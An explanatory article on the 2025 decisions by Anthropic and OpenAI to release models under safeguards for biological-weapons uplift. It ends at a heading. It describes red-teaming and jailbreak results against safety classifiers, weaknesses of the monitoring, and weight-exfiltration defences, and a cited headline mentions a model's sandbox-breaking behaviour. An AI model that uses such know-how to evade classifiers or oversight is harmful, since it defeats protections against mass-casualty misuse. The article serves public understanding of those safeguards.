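# The 2025 high-biological-capability declarations by Anthropic and OpenAI, and how governments responded

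## What is a high-biological-capability declaration, and did any law require one?

Between May and August 2025, two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, released three systems under safeguards they had reserved for models able to help people make biological weapons. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft that it had never applied to a model before. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out multi-step tasks for a user, on 17 July, and GPT-5 on 7 August. No law in the United States or the United Kingdom required either company to apply these safeguards.

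A high-biological-capability declaration is a developer's public decision to apply its safeguards for dangerous biological capability to a model, whether or not it concludes that the model has that capability. In all three cases the developer did not reach that conclusion. A declaration covers a particular model, not necessarily everything the company sells. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, alongside Opus 4 and kept it under its ordinary ASL-2 protections. GPT-5 is a bundle of models with a router that picks one for each question, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applies the high-capability label by name to the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking.

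### The terms

All three decisions were driven by concern about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other tools such as a search engine. Suppose two groups of biology students plan the same difficult but harmless experiment, one with a search engine and the other with a search engine and a chatbot. If experts mark the two sets of plans about equally, the chatbot gave no uplift. If the second set is much better, the difference is the uplift. Facts that anyone can look up provide no uplift. When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 safeguards, it said that it wanted to prevent extended help through a whole chain of work, and was not trying to block single, commonly available pieces of information such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

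A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a company's own rules call for stronger safeguards. The company sets it in advance, so that nobody has to argue about where it should be when a model is close to reaching it.

Those rules make up the company's safety framework, a published document setting out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires the company to withdraw a released model and offer a weaker one in its place if the model needs ASL-3 safeguards and the company can supply neither those safeguards nor an adequate stopgap.

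A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is more than 120 pages long. It reports, for instance, that Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of a large set of plainly forbidden requests, and to 98.76% with the ASL-3 safeguards active. Most of what outsiders know about the three declarations comes from system cards, and therefore from the companies themselves.

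A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it answers something it would normally refuse. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak reliably gets past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 deployment measures only at universal jailbreaks. This fits its concern with long, multi-step work, where an attacker who needs help at every stage has to get past the refusals every time.

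### The two thresholds

Both companies set the threshold at help for people with some scientific training but no special expertise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls this level High. Anthropic calls its equivalent CBRN-3, after the abbreviation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | Anthropic, CBRN-3 | OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
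| How much help | Significant | Meaningful, and beyond what they could get otherwise |
| What they can then do | Make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Create known threats |
| Which weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Biological and chemical |
| Compared with what | What is possible without large language models (Anthropic's yardstick for its safeguards) | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
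| What the company must do | Apply the ASL-3 deployment and security standards | Apply security controls, and misuse safeguards before outside release, both at its High standard |
| The next threshold up | Substantial uplift to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Help for an expert in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that completes the work without people |

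The "novice" in both companies' definitions has roughly a first degree in a relevant subject, and the companies were worried about how many such people there are. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level could greatly increase the number of people able to cause mass harm, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve by as much. OpenAI was concerned that biological or chemical terrorism by non-state groups would become more likely and more frequent. It defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

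The definitions differ enough that two careful assessors could disagree about the same model. A model that helps someone make a known agent, but not use it, would meet OpenAI's definition on a literal reading but not Anthropic's. Help with a radiological device could count under Anthropic's definition but not towards OpenAI's High threshold, because OpenAI had moved nuclear and radiological risks into a separate category for further research. The baselines are similar, though. OpenAI measured against 2021, before the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic measured against a world without language models. Under both definitions, a new model's help therefore counts even if an older chatbot could already give the same help.

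Neither definition sets a numerical threshold. They use the words "significantly" and "meaningful", so each company has to decide which test results qualify. OpenAI wrote that its decision reflects "holistic judgment" as well as scores.

### Failing to rule a capability out

Anthropic's policy can require added protections without proof that a model is dangerous. To keep a model at ASL-2 after full testing, the company must make a case that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. It must have mapped the likely routes to harm and have strong evidence from tests that the model lacks the relevant skills. It must also have tried hard to draw those skills out, including from versions of the model without safety training, since a thief or skilled attacker might do the same. Finally, it must informally forecast whether further training would change the results before the next round of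 tests. If it cannot make this case, it must act as though the model had passed the threshold.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold but could not "clearly rule out" the risks that ASL-3 addresses. It had ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4. It called the decision to apply ASL-3 protections precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove or adjust them if later testing put Opus 4 below the threshold. Anthropic was firmer about Claude Sonnet 4, determining that the model had not improved enough to need ASL-3.

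A company may be unable to rule out a capability either because the model is close to the threshold or because the tests are too imprecise to tell. Anthropic allowed for the second case in a footnote to its policy, which describes a long period in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still could not dismiss the risk. Outsiders cannot tell from a declaration alone which reason applied, so they have to look at the test evidence.

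OpenAI's rules were looser but led to much the same result. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reviews the standard tests and can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. None of these options matches Anthropic's instruction to assume the worst when in doubt. OpenAI did promise to start work on safeguards for any system that looked likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. But when it released ChatGPT agent as a High system, it presented that classification as a choice. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach because earlier models had already been close to the threshold and small gains add up. It repeated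 this position for GPT-5 three weeks later.

Before the declaration, OpenAI had said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), posted on 18 June, that it expected upcoming models to reach High. According to Fortune (2025), its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told the news site Axios that he expected this of some successors to o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of that spring. In the June post, OpenAI also acknowledged that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, and that they cannot definitively predict misuse in the real world.

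Readers could easily mistake the High label for a finding that the model had reached the threshold. Fortune (2025), reporting on ChatGPT agent the day after its release, explained that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. This describes the threshold accurately but claims more about the model than OpenAI did. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, was more precise and praised OpenAI for classifying the system as High "even without definitive evidence of risk".

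### The legal position

The closest thing to a legal requirement ended four months before the first declaration. Executive order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used emergency production powers to require developers of the largest models to report to the federal government. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, well above any training run publicly known at the time, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report their training runs, their measures for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of safety tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, those results had to include any tests of whether a model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state groups.

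So the order directly addressed the risk that Anthropic and OpenAI later cited. Even at full strength, it would not have required a declaration. Companies had to describe any safety measures they had taken, but the reporting rule did not require them to take any. A company could have reported that its model gave novices dangerous help and still released it as planned. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which led to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

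The federal arrangements that remained were voluntary. The Commerce Department's testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing briefing paper, lists among CAISI's tasks evaluating biosecurity risks and "establishing voluntary agreements with private sector AI companies". No state had a frontier AI safety statute in force in summer 2025 either.

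The United Kingdom had no statute on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models by agreement with their developers and had no power to demand access or to stop a release.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a set of international promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds above which it would consider a severe risk intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly this a year later. But each company chose its own thresholds, and there were no penalties for breaking the commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI had also published frameworks in 2023, before the summit, and Anthropic wrote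 only that its policy "helps satisfy" the commitments.

None of this amounted to a mandate, meaning a duty set by law and enforceable by a public authority. Anthropic and OpenAI made their declarations under rules that they had written and could change. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) classes the companies' safety frameworks as "voluntary self-governance". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens by calling the policy "our voluntary framework", and its changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026.

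### Timeline, January to August 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | President Trump revokes executive order 14110 |
| 23 January | President Trump signs executive order 14179 |
| 14 February | The UK renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
| 31 March | Anthropic issues version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 15 April | OpenAI issues version 2 of its Preparedness Framework |
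| 14 May | Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy takes effect |
| 22 May | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 |
| 22 May | The US House of Representatives passes a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
| 3 June | The US Commerce Department renames its AI Safety Institute CAISI |
| 18 June | OpenAI says that it expects upcoming models to reach High capability in biology |
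| 1 July | The US Senate votes to remove the moratorium from the bill |
| 17 July | OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent and treats it as High capability |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
| 2 August | EU duties on providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply |
| 7 August | OpenAI releases GPT-5 and treats gpt-5-thinking as High capability |

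## Why did Anthropic release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards?

Anthropic decided to put its next leading model under ASL-3 before it knew whether that model would need it. In February 2025 it had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the ordinary ASL-2 protections, having judged it far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold. But 3.7 Sonnet had improved on proxy tasks for weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to soon approach or cross the threshold. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it wanted the safeguards ready before its policy required them, and that it wanted to start early because it expected to have to refine them.

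Anthropic's policy allows it to release a model under a higher standard than it is sure the model needs, as the company pointed out when it announced the safeguards. By 22 May, though, the choice had become closer to an obligation, because Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Because the company had decided early, the safeguards existed by then. If it had waited for the test results, it would have had to find a stopgap or hold the model back while it built the safeguards.

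### How Anthropic tested the two models

Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 from several points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some versions did better on biology and others on computer security, so the company gave its decision-makers the highest score any version had reached. Its Frontier Red Team wrote a report on the results, which a separate internal team criticised. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and the chief executive then made the decision.

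Nearly all of this evidence was about biology. Anthropic did not test for chemical weapons risks itself and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared only high-level results with the company.

Most of the tests were what Anthropic calls rule-out evaluations, in which a poor result lets the company be confident that a model lacks the capability. A good result removes that reason for confidence but does not show that the model is dangerous. Showing that takes harder tests, usually with human participants, and Anthropic ran only one of those for this threshold.

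### The trial on planning a biological weapon

Anthropic recruited participants through SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that supply contract workers, and divided them into groups of eight to ten. Each group had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group used only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

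The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each with a margin of 11 to 13 percentage points. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's to get an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Anthropic compared these results with two cut-offs from its own threat analysis. Uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic called the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

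The results were uncertain enough to justify that caution. The groups were small, so the margins of error were wide. If the Opus 4 group had scored 13 points higher, its uplift would have been about 3 times, which is over the line. The scoring also changed. The LessWrong post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* gave that model's uplift at release as about 2.1 times. By the time of the Opus 4 card, Deloitte had updated its rubric and the figure was 1.53. That revision was about twice the 0.27 gap between Opus 4 and the line.

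The trial also could not have put any model over the upper cut-off of five times the control group's score. The control group scored 25%, so passing would have required more than 125%, and no plan can score more than 100%. Anthropic's alternative test for significant risk was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible too, because the control group left room for a gain of only 75. The trial could only place a model below 2.8 times or in the uncertain band above it.

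The 63% score is harder to interpret outside the trial. Anthropic called written exercises "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, which also depend on laboratory skill, access to materials and persistence. This suggests the trial overstated the danger. But Anthropic expected a real attempt to take weeks or months, and someone with that long to ask questions might get more out of the model than a participant did in two days.

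Few other companies had such a figure. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven developers. Its *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for Anthropic and "None" for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Expert testing and the virology tasks

Deloitte staff with long experience in biosecurity also spent three days questioning the models to see how much they could help with the specialised problems of weapons development. Anthropic asked the staff whether releasing each model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm, and set no numerical cut-off. The experts reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. They saw some improvement with Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many would-be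 attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside testers said Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

Anthropic used two kinds of virology test. The first was a pair of long exercises, built with Deloitte, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the contractor Signature Science, in which the model worked through a multi-step task on its own. Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the capability out and a score above 80% as evidence that the model had it. A score in between called for more testing. The second was a set of multiple-choice questions with images, written by SecureBio. Human experts average 22.1% on these questions.

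| Test | Anthropic's cut-off for concern | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
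| Weapons knowledge questions | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory research questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Close to human level |

Opus 4 scored above the upper line on the first long task, which alone would have made it hard for Anthropic to argue that the model was far below the threshold. The question sets were less useful. Even 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts on the virology questions, so Anthropic considered that test no longer informative. On weapons knowledge, both new models scored one point lower than their predecessors, and Anthropic said that human grading made those scores unreliable.

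Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up. It separately tested how well the model could help experts design new threats, and Opus 4 scored about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on most of these tests. A biosecurity specialist who questioned Opus 4 for two days found some uplift in at least one area but no overall advance.

### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day after the same tests, so comparing the two models is a useful check on the Opus 4 decision. The company put only Opus 4 under ASL-3, though it could have included both if it had just wanted to look careful. The two models' results differed in the planning trial, the experts' judgement and both of the long virology tasks.

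However, the case for keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 was weaker than the system card suggests. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the long virology tasks, in the middle band where Anthropic's own scheme called for further evaluation. Anthropic correctly noted that the model remained below its "rule-in" line of 80%, but its policy requires strong evidence that a model lacks the capability, and these scores did not provide it. The Sonnet 4 group in the planning trial had also used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned more testing and did not expect the decision to change.

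There is strong evidence that Opus 4 was more capable in biology than any earlier Claude model, but the evidence on whether it had passed the threshold is weak. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was more direct than the system card, telling TIME that in internal tests Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons, according to Obsolete's newsletter article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025).

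### Safeguards against misuse

Anthropic designed its safeguards around attackers without expert training, who would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. They would need a universal jailbreak that kept working and did not make the model's answers much worse. Anthropic's policy says that a model under ASL-3 must be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company interpreted this to mean that the safeguards must put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, but need not work every time.

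Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests, as it did with earlier models. For Opus 4 it added another layer, Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate language models that check each message to Claude and each answer from it, and block the exchange if it falls into a narrow class of harmful biology. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses into three groups: prohibited, acceptable but close to prohibited, and clearly acceptable. It then had a model generate examples of each group and trained the classifiers on them.

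Other systems review conversations afterwards, using slower and more powerful classifiers because no user is waiting for an answer. This offline monitoring cannot stop an exchange as it happens, and Anthropic's limits on keeping user data restrict how much it can examine. Anthropic uses it mainly to find jailbreaks that got through and to count how often the live classifiers block something harmless. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks on sale.

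Anthropic also pays people to report jailbreaks. Before the launch, it ran a trial of this bug bounty with HackerOne, which manages such programmes, using the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rewards for a universal jailbreak ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic estimated that a skilled tester might need 50 hours to find a good one, which makes the top reward worth $520 an hour.

When someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic has a language model write many variations on it and retrains a classifier to block them. It tried this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing, and training on the first half cut the success rate of attacks in the second half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. After the retraining, the classifiers wrongly blocked 21.5% of one set of graduate-level biology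 questions, up from 17.9%.

Some researchers need answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic checks by hand whether their organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the company's rules in the past. It can then exempt them from particular classifiers, but it still monitors their use and can switch the classifiers back on.

### How well the classifiers worked

The best-known test predates Opus 4 and is described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, none of them found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the test questions.

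Attackers did succeed in a later public challenge, where Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each and about 50 on average. Anthropic found that the successful answers usually had less detail than an unguarded model's. Averaged over the eight questions, they scored about 4.8 on its rubrics, compared with about 7 for the unguarded model. Anthropic acknowledged that part of this gap arose because attackers moved on to the next question as soon as they had a passing score.

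These results are weaker evidence about Opus 4 than they first appear, because the classifiers in the public challenge covered chemical weapons and those on Opus 4 covered biological ones. Opus 4's system also used smaller classifiers with a lower target for wrongly blocked messages, and Anthropic warned that it might be less robust than the earlier results implied. Before the release, Anthropic tested the newer classifiers with human attackers and automated attacks. The human testers found several jailbreaks that drew out relevant information, in most cases much less complete and accurate than an unguarded model's, and Anthropic said that it had effective fixes for them. In the automated tests, the classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attempts to get harmful biology answers with known jailbreaks, and everything in a set drawn from an internal trial on planning an attack. They also blocked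 98.3% of attacks saved from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the older system. All of these figures are Anthropic's own, and high scores against known attacks do not show how well the classifiers would block new ones.

Even with the safeguards, Anthropic expected that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less", or at most about 73 days a year. It thought the risk on those days would still be lower than before, because jailbreaks tend to make the model's answers worse. It described the extra computation the classifiers required as "moderate".

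At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, though Anthropic said it was considering adding some other CBRN threats. Anthropic also said its protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a small amount of help.

### Protecting the model's weights

Someone who stole the model's weights could bypass all of these safeguards by running the model on other computers without the classifiers. The other half of ASL-3 therefore covers security, and Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. Many are standard at security-conscious companies, such as allowing only approved software on staff laptops and requiring extra review for changes to the most sensitive code. Anthropic counted 5.2% of its employees as working in security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% that its policy anticipated.

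An employee who needs access to the model's weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. An attacker who breaks into one employee's account is therefore much less likely to be able to steal the weights.

The other control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic considered this its most unusual measure, and it works because the weights are very large files. Anthropic has not published their size or its speed limits, but if they took up one terabyte, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them at 10 megabytes a second, or about 12 days at 1 megabyte a second. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, the copy would take less than 14 minutes, and the security team might not notice until it was over. A strict limit gives the team hours or days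 to see the unusual traffic and block it. The limit need not slow ordinary answers to users much, because they are short pieces of text.

In May 2025 these limits were still preliminary. Anthropic said it expected that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would eventually become very difficult, which implies that it was not yet very difficult.

The security standard also excluded theft by state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and by about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. It covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, untargeted attacks by states and what Anthropic calls basic insiders. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would not meaningfully increase the excluded attackers' ability to do harm. That is plausible for a state with its own weapons programme, but the argument does not address a state stealing the weights and passing them on. Anthropic considered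 it unlikely that a stolen copy could become widely available without the company noticing and acting.

Sophisticated insiders were also out of scope, under an exclusion that Anthropic had widened eight days before the release. It defined them as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request it. These are the employees best placed to steal the model. The two-person rule makes theft harder for them too, but Anthropic did not claim that its defences could stop them.

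Weight security was still a concern 18 months later. HuffPost Greece (*Anthropic*, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced in an article of 30 November 2026 that the company would postpone training its next generation of models from November to January, partly to protect the weights better. He said no security incident had prompted the delay.

### How Anthropic classifies its models now

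Anthropic had kept the option of withdrawing the ASL-3 measures, but they became standard for its leading models, and it released Claude Opus 4.5 under them in November 2025.

By 2026 Anthropic was selling its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable is for general use and has extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions, for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Mythos turns the exemptions of 2025 into a separate product. Fable's restrictions were too broad at first. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% to reduce mistakes, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives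 with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that biology blocks had fallen by about another 40% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks, and users who hit a block got an answer from Claude Opus 5, an older model. Anthropic said that the safeguards were as robust as before.

In September 2026 Anthropic gave a public example of the misuse that the safeguards are meant to catch. It said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Anthropic had designed the 2025 safeguards mainly with novices in mind, rather than trained scientists.

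In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons and is close to the old CBRN-3, and CB-2 concerns help with novel ones. In the 1 September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model has CB-1 capability. It had said of Opus 4 only that it could not rule the capability out.

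Anthropic has not said the same of CB-2. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it judged that the model had not crossed that threshold, though it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revision to the CB-2 threshold in August, so the June judgement applied an earlier definition.

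## Why did OpenAI treat ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as high biological capability?

On 18 June 2025, a month before its first declaration, OpenAI warned that it expected coming models to reach High capability in biology. At the time, it placed o3, its main reasoning model, below that threshold. Like Anthropic, OpenAI built much of the planned protection before it had a model that needed it. It had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3 and several other models, and it used the experience to improve its filters and how its staff reviewed suspicious accounts.

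In the June post, OpenAI also said it was unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. It promised not to release a High model until it was confident that it had reduced the risk enough, even if that meant a delay, fewer users or missing features. The public would get general explanations of biology without the step-by-step detail that a novice lacks, while institutions that OpenAI had vetted would get fuller answers. The company was also investing in laboratory studies of how well novices do harmless stand-in tasks with a model's help, but neither of its system cards that summer included results from such a study.

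### How ChatGPT agent performed

ChatGPT agent followed 29 days later. It belongs to the same model family as o3 and can also do lengthy online research, operate a web browser and run code. Web access made it harder to test, because the model could find an answer online instead of working it out. For the biology tests, OpenAI used versions without safety training where it could, and tried to remove answers that the model could look up.

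| Test | Human score | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in 108 published laboratory protocols | PhD scientists: median 42%, consensus 54% | Highest of the models compared, but below both |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | PhD scientists: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two |
| 350 virology questions with images | Average 40% | Above, but no better than earlier models |
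| Long written questions on the stages of making a weapon | None given | Above 20% at every stage, as was o3 |

Removing answers that models could look up changed o3's result on the protocol test. Each question introduces a serious error into a published procedure, describes the failed result and asks for a fix. OpenAI compared the models with 19 PhD scientists who had more than a year of laboratory experience. When it released o3, it reported a score of 43%, one point above the median scientist. After OpenAI removed more of these answers, o3 fell below the median. ChatGPT agent scored higher than that, but still below the median.

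SecureBio, the non-profit that had also written tests for Anthropic, had eight staff members compare the agent with o3. They rated the two about equal on most tasks, but the agent did better on tasks that required finding and combining several sources. Two of the testers, both virologists, spent about ten hours questioning the agent and noticed that it gave more accurate references than earlier models and could handle several connected requests at once. On ten questions from SecureBio's World-Class Biology test, which covers expertise that few scientists have, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten attempts.

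SecureBio had chosen those ten questions because they require a thorough literature search and o3 usually gets them wrong. This was a sensible way to check whether the agent could do anything o3 could not, but it doesn't measure how much better the agent was on the whole test. With only ten questions, o3 would get four or more right in about one attempt in 20 if it had a 15% chance on each. On 15 hard virology questions, the agent failed just as o3 had. It scored below o3 on questions from two other tests, but during that testing it had begun to give short, hurried answers, apparently because of a change to the product.

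OpenAI also invited seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity to use a version of the agent without safety training for three to five hours each. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They rated it close to an expert on knowledge questions but lower on tasks it had to carry out itself, partly because of technical glitches. They thought it might do days of research in minutes.

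The seven specialists expected the agent to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills, and the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars, even for a semi-experienced person. This only weakly supports a High classification, because OpenAI's threshold concerns people with only basic training. However, the specialists also said the real threat was a resourceful novice who was willing to persist.

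Experts from Signature Science, a national security contractor, examined whether the agent could help design new biological threats, a capability closer to OpenAI's next threshold, Critical. They found that it could bring together published work but did not help significantly more than existing resources.

### Whether small gains add up to a crossing

OpenAI argued for caution because small gains add up when earlier models were already close to the threshold. It did not claim that any of these results put the agent over it. The obvious objection is that the agent scored much like o3, which OpenAI had placed below the threshold a month earlier.

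OpenAI's argument answers part of this objection. A developer that compares each model only with the one before it can always say that little has changed, and might pass a threshold without noticing. Because OpenAI measured High against the tools of 2021 rather than the previous model, the agent could be very similar to o3 and still cross the threshold. But then o3 may have crossed it too, and OpenAI did not explain why it had rated o3 below the threshold.

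The argument also depends on how close the earlier models were to the threshold, and OpenAI gave no measure of that. It would apply equally well to later models, so it cannot explain why OpenAI changed its classification in July rather than in the spring, with o3. The agent's better use of scattered sources is a more specific reason. Someone untrained in a field may not know which papers to look for or how to combine their findings, so a model that does this well could help a novice more than its scores on knowledge tests suggest. But the evidence for this improvement is ten selected questions and a few days of expert testing. I think that is enough to justify a precaution but far too little to establish a finding, and OpenAI presented it in roughly those terms.

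### The novice quizzes

OpenAI also tested novices directly. It first tried the method on experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) with no background in biosafety. A contractor then recruited people with backgrounds in science and technology subjects other than biology. Everyone had at least a day to get used to ChatGPT agent, then took two one-hour quizzes, each with 10 to 15 questions about making a particular biological weapon. They could use search engines and other resources for one quiz, and had ChatGPT agent for the other. Markers gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

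| | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quiz | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points (−3 to +15) |
| Second quiz | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points (−13 to +11) |

The ranges in the last column follow from the margins OpenAI published for each group. On the first quiz, the results are consistent with anything from a small loss to a 15-point gain. A gain that large would raise a novice's score by a third.

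OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, which it set at a Cohen's d of 0.6. This means the gap between the two groups' average scores is 0.6 times the typical spread of individual scores, so the average person with the agent would do better than about 73% of the people without it. Judging from the published margins, an effect that size would have been a gain of about 14 points on the first quiz and 16 on the second.

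OpenAI then tested whether the gain exceeded this benchmark and found no sign that it did (p = 0.95 on the first quiz and 0.99 on the second). These results are reasonable evidence against a very large effect but no evidence against a moderate one, because OpenAI did not test whether the effect was zero. A true gain of ten points on the first quiz would raise a novice's score by more than a fifth, and a test against a 14-point benchmark would not normally detect it.

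The participants also used a pre-release version of the product with its safeguards working. If the agent gave them little help, it may have lacked useful information or refused to provide it. The quizzes therefore tested the safeguards, and cannot show what someone could learn after getting past them. They also don't directly measure what the model can do, which is what the High threshold concerns. The uplift on OpenAI's first quiz works out at 1.13 times, but comparing that figure with Opus 4's gives little indication of which company's model was more dangerous, because Anthropic had removed the safeguards for its planning trial.

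OpenAI relied on the quizzes more than the results justify. One remaining risk was that users might assemble dangerous information from many answers that each looked harmless. OpenAI judged this risk low because "novices were unable to gain significant uplift" in the study, but the results support that claim only if "significant" means large.

### Training, monitoring and bans

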